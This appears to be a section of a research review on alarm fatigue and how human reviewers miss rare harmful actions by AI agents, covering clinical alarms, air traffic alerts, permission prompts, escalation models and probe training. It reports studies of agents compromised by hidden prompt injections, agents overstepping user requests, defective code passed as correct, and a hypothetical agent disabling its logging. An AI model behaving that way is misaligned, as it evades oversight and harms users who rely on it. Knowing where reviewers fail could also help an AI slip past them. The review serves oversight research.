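Intensive-care nurses have worked with mostly false alarms for decades. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive-care units for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. Of 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm, nurse scientists judged 88.8% false. Even true alarms often needed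 no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

Staff may stop reacting to alerts when most of them are false. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video cameras to look for alarm fatigue in a children's hospital. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Only 12.9% of alarms about a patient's condition needed action in intensive care, and only 1.0% on the ward. For potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, the researchers measured how long the nurse took to come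 in or look through a window. They compared this time with how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

| Alarms in the previous two hours that needed no action | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

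These estimates come from a statistical model, and the raw ward data look less regular. After 80 or more needless alarms, nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than after 0–29 needless alarms. But they took more than 57 minutes to answer a quarter of them, compared with more than 18 minutes after 0–29. The slowing on the ward came mainly from some very late responses.

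The study had too few nurses and patients to rule out other explanations. A child whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours may be in a busier part of the ward, or the nurse may have correctly learned that the monitor goes off needlessly. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports later research by Bonafide and colleagues that linked responses to other factors, including the severity of the child's condition, the number of patients per nurse and how long the nurse had been working.

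### Responding as often as alarms are true

Laboratory experiments can control how often alarms are true. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which 138 students did a demanding task while being interrupted by alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered nearly all of them or nearly none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the paper, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

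Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a share q of alarms is true and a person answers that same share at random, the proportion of correct decisions is

q² + (1 − q)²

When 25% of alarms are true, a person who matches by answering a random 25% of them makes the correct decision 62.5% of the time, while ignoring every alarm is correct 75% of the time. If a miss is more than three times as bad as a needless response, the person should answer every alarm. In either case, answering all the alarms or none of them is better than matching. A reviewer who matched in the filter example would open 90 of the 2,088 flagged transcripts and find about four of the bad ones.

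Later experiments suggest that people rarely behave this way when they can check an alarm. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments in which a total of 256 people played operators in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system with fixed hit and false-alarm rates flagged containers as faulty. By changing how common faults were, they varied the precision of the alarms from 10% to 90%.

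In the first experiment, people had no way to check an alarm. When 10% of the alarms were true, they answered about 16% of all alarms, and when 70% or more were true, they answered nearly all. The averages suggested that people matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, but many individuals did not. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered almost all.

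In the second experiment, people could spend about eight seconds looking at data that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. The tendency to ignore alarms almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, people checked most of them and made the right decision about 98% of the time. This fell to 82% when 70% of alarms were true, because people then trusted more alarms without checking. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference. But when the researchers added another task, people whose alarms were true only 10% of the time went back to ignoring most of them.

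A flagged transcript is an alarm that the reviewer can check, so these results suggest that reviewers with enough time will keep opening their alerts. However, reading a transcript takes minutes and may still leave the reviewer unsure.

### The cry-wolf dispute

Air traffic controllers receive an alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used records of 495 alerts to test whether false alerts had taught controllers to ignore true ones. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres.

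Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that responses at these centres were slower. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. In a companion paper on five centres, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), Wickens and colleagues found that centres with more false alerts did not have more aircraft come too close together.

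This is good evidence that many unanswered alerts do not by themselves show alarm fatigue, since leaving a false alert unanswered is correct. It is weaker evidence that people can tolerate any amount of false alerts, because even at the worst centre 42% of alerts were true. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995) in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and slowly when only 25% were. The share of true alerts was above 25% at every centre, but it is far below that for the hospital alarms and the filter's alerts.

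Controllers also watch the aircraft that the software tracks, so an alert often repeats what they already know. But a transcript reviewer usually learns about a case from the alert. The closest comparison may be conflicts that controllers had trouble visualising. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers depended more on the system to warn them of these conflicts, but complied less with its alerts.

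Other studies of air traffic alerts give higher figures. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances for controllers handling aircraft between airports. Their estimate drew partly on how often controllers responded, so it can't show whether controllers wrongly ignored alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African system to be false, so a controller who ignored every alert would have missed two real ones.

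### Ignoring an alert and missing a target

In the low-prevalence effect, people miss something that nobody has pointed out, whereas in alarm fatigue they discount an alert that points to it. A company can measure the two separately. The share of alerts that reviewers open, and how soon they open them, shows whether they are discounting alerts. Among the bad transcripts they open, the share they recognise as bad shows whether they are missing targets.

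The same reviewer can both ignore alerts and misjudge the ones they open, because a filtered stream may still contain few bad cases. Bad transcripts make up 4.3% of the filter's output, which is almost the same prevalence as in the rare condition of the road-hazard experiment, where drivers who got feedback after every clip missed 40% of hazards. If reviewers open 70% of their alerts and miss 30% of the bad transcripts they open, they will find 44 of the original 100 bad transcripts. Of the other 56, the filter missed 10, and reviewers left 27 unopened and misjudged 19.

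Flagged transcripts are also harder to judge than a random sample, because the filter has removed most of the obviously innocent ones and the innocent ones that remain share features with real misbehaviour. A reviewer's d′ may therefore be lower on flagged transcripts, even if the filter marks the suspicious passage so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for it.

### When is it right to discount an alert?

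Low precision justifies ignoring alerts only if checking them takes more effort than the discoveries are worth. If a flagged transcript takes 10 minutes to read, the 2,088 alerts take 348 hours, or just under four hours for each bad transcript found. Four hours is worth spending to discover a break-in but hard to justify for a clumsy shortcut. If misbehaviour became ten times rarer, finding each bad transcript would take about 37 hours, and ignoring some alerts might become reasonable.

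Reviewers should not discount all alerts equally, however, because some kinds are much more often worth checking. In the children's intensive-care unit, 39% of alarms about oxygen levels needed action, compared with 1% of those about heart rate. The heart-rate alarms were nearly all accurate, but the changes they reported were harmless. Nurses should ideally respond faster to oxygen alarms than to heart-rate alarms. But the text message on the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse outside the room could not tell which kind it was. An AI filter that reports only that a transcript is suspicious creates the same problem.

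Discounting alerts can free time for other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that as false traffic alerts became more common, student pilots complied less with traffic alerts and did better on a tracking task similar to flying. But a reviewer who has stopped opening a certain kind of alert will not notice if it later becomes accurate.

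### Can a system send people too many cases?

A stricter filter catches fewer bad transcripts but also gives reviewers fewer alerts to check. In the equal-variance model, tightening the example filter until it wrongly flags only 0.2% of good transcripts would lower its hit rate from 90% to about 68%. Reviewers would then get 268 transcripts, about a quarter of them bad. If they judged all 268 correctly, they would find 68 bad transcripts. With the looser filter, they would find more only if they correctly judged over three-quarters of the bad transcripts among its 2,088 alerts.

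*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off for agents that must ask a person before taking risky actions. Turan labelled 125 agent actions by hand, and an AI model gave the less clear-cut ones a risk score. A guard program allows low-scoring actions and sends the rest to a person. Turan counts letting through an action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, if reviewers never make mistakes, the best policy is to send them nearly everything.

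Turan then assumes that reviewers tire. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's accuracy is 100% for the first C reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, accuracy reaches 20% by the 65th review.

| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
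|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse in each case because reviewing harmless actions leaves reviewers with less attention for later, dangerous ones. Suppose ten dangerous actions are still to come, the reviewer's reliability is falling, and one extra review lowers the chance of catching each of them by two percentage points. That review then loses 0.2 catches on average. If the extra action has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the reviewer would catch it 60% of the time, reviewing it gains only 0.06 catches.

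No people took part in the study. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and says that the peak in safety follows from that assumption. A language model played the three "reviewer" personas who disagreed about which actions were risky. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which may or may not resemble agreement among people.

The figures of 64% and 72% are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's labels. Where only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, escalating 64% of all actions would overwhelm any reviewer. The formula also counts only how many cases a person has reviewed, so it treats true and false alerts as equally tiring. It therefore describes overload but not the loss of trust that false alarms may cause. The general argument that reviewers have a limit is sound, but finding that limit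 for AI review requires measuring real reviewers.

### Systems that choose which cases people see

In *learning to defer*, a system decides easy cases itself and passes the hard ones to a person. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested how this changes the mix of cases people see. They trained three such systems on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which belonged to the rarer class. When the systems passed on about 10% of all cases, they passed on 38–48% of the rarer class. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, the rarer class would have made up roughly 12–16% of what people saw. In a test with galaxy images, they made one class scarce in training. Under two of the three methods, its share of the deferred cases then rose from about half to about 90%.

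The researchers then tested how such a mix affects people by asking 226 online participants to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, without feedback. Depending on the group, 10%, 50% or 90% of the galaxies were smooth. Participants recognised 79% of the smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when the mix was even, and 62% when they were common. The same pattern held for non-smooth galaxies. People did worst on whichever class was common, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

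On average, people seem to have kept their answers too close to an even split. They called about 57% of the galaxies smooth when 90% were, and about 39% when 10% were. Their ability to tell the classes apart (d′) was similar in all three groups, at roughly 1.2 to 1.4, so the mix mainly shifted their threshold for calling a galaxy smooth. This resembles Levari and colleagues' finding that people widen a rare category, which also occurred without feedback. Nobody had told the participants what mix to expect, and they had first seen six examples of each class, which may have led them to expect an even mix.

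Pesenti and colleagues tentatively explain the result by a "test-taker's effect", in which students who have answered "A" several times in a row start to doubt themselves and switch. They found that in the uneven groups, switches after longer runs of identical answers were more often wrong. But that pattern would appear even if people ignored their previous answers. Long runs mostly consist of the common answer, so people who switch after a long run are usually switching to the rare answer, which is usually wrong. Without any self-doubt, the error rates in the mostly smooth group would still make the accuracy of switches fall from about 64% after a single answer to 43% after a run of five. The evidence for the shift in criterion is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

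Reviewers of flagged AI transcripts could make either kind of mistake, depending on what they know about the filter. Manzey and colleagues told their participants how often the alarms were true, and those who were busy or couldn't check ignored many of the alarms. Reviewers who know nothing about the filter and get no feedback might expect about half of its alerts to be true. The galaxy participants misjudged the common class about 35% of the time. At that rate, these reviewers would wrongly call about 700 of the 1,998 innocent transcripts bad.

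## How well do people catch harmful actions by AI agents?

Nearly all of an AI agent's permission prompts are for harmless actions, so users have good reason to stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment on what happens when a prompt is for a dangerous action.

In manual mode, the coding agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with it in a mock coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

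Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. The check blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

The check blocked 800 commands testers approved, while testers refused only six the check allowed. Another 137 commands were caught by both, and 110 were missed by both. Testers refused 15% of the commands the check blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Adding a human reviewer like these testers to the check would have raised the total caught from 937 to just 943.

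### Rarity, habit and time on task

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, in which attention declines with time on task. But by then testers had also seen dozens of harmless requests and pressed "approve" many times, so the rarity of dangerous commands and a habit of approving could also have contributed. Anthropic did not vary the share of dangerous prompts, so the experiment cannot separate these effects.

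Learning that danger is rare should not be enough to make someone approve an obviously dangerous command. A tester who began with no idea of the rate should have expected about 14% of prompts to be dangerous after seeing five harmless ones, and 2% after seeing 50. That lowers the odds of danger by a factor of about eight. But a command that would wipe a database might be thousands of times likelier in a dangerous prompt than in a harmless one, which easily outweighs the lower starting odds. Many testers probably didn't read the command, didn't recognise the danger or didn't care.

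It would have been reasonable for the testers not to care, because they had nothing of their own at stake and wiping a mock project harms nobody. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. The figure for users working on their own code could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when the dangerous prompt would appear. If it appeared late mainly for testers who worked quickly and so got through more prompts, some of the fall from 17% to 5% may be due to differences between the testers.

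The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check. If testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject prompts in general, their discrimination (d′) was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, so they were both poor at recognising danger and reluctant to refuse. If they refused only 0.5%, d′ was about 1.5, and more of their misses came from reluctance to refuse.

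Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about protection against hidden malicious instructions.

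The new default also changes which prompts users see. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. Someone who used to see a long series of routine requests will now mostly see requests that a classifier has already judged risky.

### What users do in ordinary work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many approve them by reflex. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to say no. However, they may reject a plan because it is a poor way to write the program, so this does not show that they would notice a dangerous one.

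Users' settings are better evidence that they avoid reviewing agents' actions. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people who used agents said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

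*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it may authorise anything hidden in the script. A user who never sees a prompt, or can't tell what it means, will miss a harmful action whatever their criterion for calling an action harmful.

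In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they paid more attention when work was important or risky. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. This single account is weak evidence that reports of failures can change how users review agents' work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

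This comparison cannot show that auto mode caused less harm. Users chose their own mode, and those doing risky work may have preferred to approve each action themselves. Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be seriously harmful, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

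### Experiments in which failures were common

People can miss most failures even when every session contains one. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's hiring advice. Each person did three tasks, all with an attack, and was then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of those who had seen a single disclaimer at the start said yes or were unsure, compared with 20% of those who saw a warning beside every reply and 25% of those whose work was interrupted by an alert. The differences between the warnings are uncertain because the paper gives conflicting group sizes.

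Attack prevalence in that experiment was 100%, but people who noticed no attacks could not learn that they were common. The researchers also encouraged participants to concentrate on the task and did not ask them to look for attacks.

People do better when their task is to judge the agent's actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, six of which broke a restriction that the user had set. People who saw only a short description of each action blocked 45% of the unsafe actions and 8% of the safe ones. Another group, who saw the original restriction, the agent's relevant earlier steps and their combined effect, blocked 76% of the unsafe actions and 14% of the safe ones. These rates imply a d′ of 1.3 for the first group and 1.8 for the second, and a criterion of 0.75 for the first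 and 0.2 for the second. The fuller display seems to have made people both better at recognising unsafe actions and more willing to block actions.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They may have allowed some of the overreaching actions deliberately. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well appreciate. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions.

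Yan's study also unintentionally varied prevalence. For another 44 people, an AI model automatically allowed eight necessary actions and could send the other ten to the user. This raised the share of prompts that overstepped the task from 39% to 70%. These people blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, a slightly smaller share than the first group, so there is no sign that the higher prevalence made them stricter. But they also reviewed fewer actions and knew that a model was helping, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prevalence.

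### Plausible work and misplaced confidence

Harmful actions are hardest to catch when the agent's work looks finished and correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but was still wrong in the other two.

The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), although two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect of some kind. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The feedback may explain the improvement, but they also had more practice by then.

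A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, although the difference remained after the researchers allowed for difficulty. Overall, programmers fixed about 40% of silent defects, whether these came before or after a visible failure. If the pattern is real, an occasional obvious failure would do little to keep reviewers alert.

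*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with a web-browsing agent. In the first of three studies, each with 12 participants, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. A redesigned display later helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

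Explanations can also make errors harder to notice. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and people who saw an AI-written explanation of the answer were less likely to detect errors.

### When the AI gets worse

Reviewers may also fail to notice that a system's error rate has changed. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told participants the AI was 96% accurate, but it was actually 90% accurate in the first ten cases, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

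Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% in the last ten cases, where the AI was always wrong, so they rejected 58% of its errors. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. This is an example of a harmful wrong prior, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of time, because everyone saw the AI get worse in the same order. The last block also paired each sound with an image from a different recording.

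| | People | Share of cases with a problem | Problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues, one-off disclaimer | Part of 303 | 100% | 8.6% of people noticed anything |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | 67%, half of them silent | 39% of silent defects |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 | 39% | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 50% | 45% |
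| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 20 | 50% | 76% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last ten cases | 48 | 100% | 58% |

Detection does not rise steadily with the share of bad cases, but the tasks were too different for this to be good evidence about prevalence. People's main task seems to matter more. The two lowest figures come from experiments in which people had other work to finish and the problem appeared while they were doing it. Where people's main job was to judge each action or case, they caught roughly half or more. Anthropic's 13.6% is therefore relevant to users who approve actions while they work, but it probably underestimates how much transcript graders would catch.

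*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes another study that compared ways of overseeing agents that operate a computer. The oversight method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on whether users could correct those actions.

### Signs that review is failing

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs. They warn that developers who train agents on careless approvals could end up with agents whose work is easier to approve without thinking. They suggest several signs that a company could monitor, but they did not test these signs, and each has at least one other possible explanation.

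| Proposed sign | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same | The reviewer has become more skilled |
| The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often | The agent has improved |
| The reviewer stops asking for more information when stakes rise | The first screen now shows enough |
| The reviewer misses planted errors | The planted errors are unusually subtle |

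The disagreement rate is especially hard to interpret when the prevalence of bad actions changes. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of bad actions and 2% of good ones. If 10% of actions are bad, the reviewer rejects 9.8% of all actions. If the agent improves and only 1% are bad, the reviewer rejects 2.8%. The disagreement rate has fallen by more than two-thirds, although the reviewer is as careful as before.

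There is some evidence that review time indicates how well people review. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. The most direct way to measure misses is to plant errors and count how many reviewers fail to catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well.

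The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). This is the only psychological bias the Act names, and the provision does not mention the mix of cases that overseers see. The Act's duties start on different dates, so this one may not yet bind every provider.

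### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to review mostly red-team or mostly ordinary AI cases and then had everyone judge the same mixed set. The X-ray and phishing experiments used this design on other material. Epping and colleagues came close by varying the share of cancerous cells in labellers' feedback, but their participants labelled images rather than AI cases, and the feedback continued throughout.

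The simplest version would have two groups of reviewers. One group would first judge 200 red-team agent transcripts, half of them bad, while the other would judge 200 ordinary ones, 2% of them bad. Both groups would then judge the same 100 new transcripts, 20 of them bad, without feedback. The researchers would record verdicts and reading time, and ask each reviewer how many of 10,000 ordinary sessions they expect to contain misbehaviour. This would separate changes in how common reviewers think misbehaviour is, how readily they flag it, how well they tell bad transcripts from good ones, and how much effort they make.

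However, red-team cases contain misbehaviour more often than ordinary ones and also show people provoking the agent. If the first group flagged more of the shared transcripts, the cause could be the higher rate of misbehaviour or the sight of the provocation. Two more groups would help to separate these causes. One would read red-team transcripts in which most attempts failed, and the other would read ordinary transcripts selected so that half contained misbehaviour.

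If people's criteria normally vary by about 0.4, around 35 reviewers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.3. Reading time is a bigger obstacle than the number of reviewers. At 20 minutes per transcript, each reviewer would need 100 hours to read 300 transcripts. Two-minute excerpts would reduce this to ten hours, but would also remove much of the searching that makes long transcripts difficult.

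The researchers would also have to decide whether to give feedback during the first stage, since feedback can reverse the effect of rarity. They could give it to a random half of each group to see whether it has this effect with AI transcripts too. A second test a week later, using new cases, would show whether any difference between the groups lasts beyond the training session.

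## Which remedies have been tested, and what do they cost?

Companies can try to help their reviewers without waiting for that experiment, because psychologists have spent two decades looking for ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Many attempts have failed. Others made people more willing to report a target, so they missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms. A few seem to have made people better at searching, but mainly for the kinds of target they had recently seen.

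### Bursts of common targets

Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. According to Peltier and Becker's *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), the only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback.

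Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment in which people practised on 300 simulated X-rays of luggage, half of which contained a target, then judged 1,000 more without feedback, only 2% of which did. The researchers interspersed these with ten bursts of 40 extra X-rays, half containing targets, and gave feedback during the bursts. People then missed targets no more often at 2% prevalence than at 50%. But they raised more false alarms, and their discrimination (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly relaxed their criterion for reporting a target. The bursts added 400 images to a workload of 1,000.

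Caruso and colleagues attribute the result to people's expectations. Feedback came only during the bursts, so people used the bursts to estimate how common targets were and kept expecting targets afterwards.

Two later studies tried bursts on cytologists and on newly trained airport screeners. In both, the bursts relaxed people's criterion and improved their discrimination. Hopkin reports that the screeners still did better in the final set of bags, when banned objects had become scarce again. Some of that gain could have come from practice, because this was the fifth set they had checked.

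It is unclear how long the effect of a burst lasts. Chen and Howe say that it wears off within a few dozen images, but in Wolfe's skin-lesion study, a block with many cancers still influenced people at the end of the next 80 images. If the effect wears off after a few dozen cases, however long they take, it would last a day or two for a grader who reads three transcripts an hour, but less than an hour for a user who approves a command every minute.

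### Probes scattered through the stream

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether single probes would work as well as bursts. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each student judged two blocks of 250 displays without feedback, and 10% of the displays contained a T. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback to one of the blocks. About half of the students saw the added displays together as a burst, and half of those displays contained a T. The other students saw them scattered at random, and every one contained a T.

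Both methods improved detection in the original 250 displays by similar amounts. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less and did not reliably change. Students took about 8% longer to answer "absent" in the blocks with added displays. But the scattered probes contained twice as many Ts as the burst, so the experiment cannot show that scattering works as well with the same number of Ts.

The second experiment tested whether probes showing one kind of target help people find another kind. Students looked for either a T or an O, and each letter appeared in 10% of the 150 original displays. The researchers added 50 probes and varied how many of them showed each letter. The table gives the change in the hit rate for a letter, divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The values in the middle column follow from the experiment's design.

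| Share of probes that showed the letter | Letter's prevalence with the probes included | Change in hit rate for that letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Students did not get better at finding a letter that never appeared among the probes. They found it slightly less often, which could easily be chance, although the letter also became a smaller share of everything they saw. They searched longer before answering "absent", but this did not help them find the letter.

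In the third experiment, the researchers tracked the eyes of 32 students while 80% of the probes showed one letter and 20% the other. Probes raised the overall hit rate from 68% to 76%. In displays that contained a target, students never looked at it 17.8% of the time without probes and 12.5% of the time with them. Probes also changed where students looked first. If most probes showed an O, students spent more of their first dozen glances on the Qs, which resemble it. They still looked at about the same number of letters before giving up, and were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

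In the fourth experiment, 43 students got feedback on the probes and 38 did not. Probes raised the hit rate for the commonly probed letter from 70.5% to 78.9%. The hit rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not statistically significant. Feedback did not reliably change the benefit of probes. Students who received it did better overall, but their advantage was not reliably larger in the block with feedback than in the block without, so they may have been better searchers to begin with. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because people miss about 30% of probes and an unnoticed probe can't make targets seem more common.

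### Criterion or guidance?

The 2007 bursts made people more willing to say a target was present, which also brings more false alarms. The 2026 probes appear instead to have guided people's eyes towards the right objects. This difference matters to a company that wants to use probes, because better guidance need not bring more false alarms.

The unchanged false-alarm rate, which Becker and colleagues cite as evidence that probes improved discrimination, is weak evidence by itself because their students hardly ever raised a false alarm. If the rate began at 1%, loosening the criterion enough to raise hits from 68% to 76% would have raised false alarms only to about 1.8%. The eye movements are better evidence, because a person who demands less evidence from each letter has no reason to look at the target more often.

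The two results may have the same cause, because in both experiments people came to expect more targets than the original images contained. Someone who expects more weapons in general may be quicker to call a dark shape a weapon, while someone who expects an O knows which shapes to inspect first. Both effects could occur when a grader reads a transcript.

### When the real failure is of a new kind

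Suppose a company takes its probes from a red team that hid instructions in emails and got an agent to obey them. The probes could teach reviewers to go straight to the emails in each transcript. Then suppose an agent that nobody has attacked switches off a log because logging was slowing down its task. If reviewers behave like Becker's students, the probes will not help them catch this. Reviewers would catch more of the probes, so the company's detection figures would improve, even though reviewers were as likely as before to miss the new failure.

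People are more likely to catch a new failure if it resembles the old ones. In the 2007 burst experiment, the guns and knives in the bursts were different from the ones people later had to find. Chen and Howe describe another experiment from that paper, in which people found a rare tool more often when a different tool was common. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

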